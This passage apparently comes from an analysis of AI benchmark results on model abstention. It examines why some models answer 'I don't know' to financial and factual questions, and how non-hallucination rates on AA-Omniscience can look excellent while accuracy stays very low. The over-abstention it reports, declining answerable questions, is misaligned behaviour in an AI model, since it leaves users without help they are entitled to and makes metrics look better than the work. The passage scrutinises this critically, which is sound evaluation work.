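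These figures don't show how OpenAI trained the model. The behaviour could come from a reward that heavily penalised wrong answers, from fine-tuning on many examples of "I don't know", or from the prompt. The prompt contained no financial data and stated that the model had no tools or internet access, so a model that follows instructions literally might treat the "available information" as insufficient. Li and colleagues also ran the OpenAI models through Codex, OpenAI's coding system, at the lowest reasoning setting. Separating these causes would require varying the prompt and comparing versions of the model from before and after abstention training.

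Developers' own figures on AA-Omniscience, the factual recall test, are also hard to interpret. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones puts the K2 team's largest model only about 4 points above a model that always abstains, though few models in the original test did even that well. Nemotron 3 Ultra's non-hallucination rate is slightly higher, but it is hard to judge without knowing the model's accuracy. For example, a model that behaved on AA-Omniscience as Astra did on the financial questions would have a non-hallucination rate above 99% while answering only 3.5% of the questions correctly.
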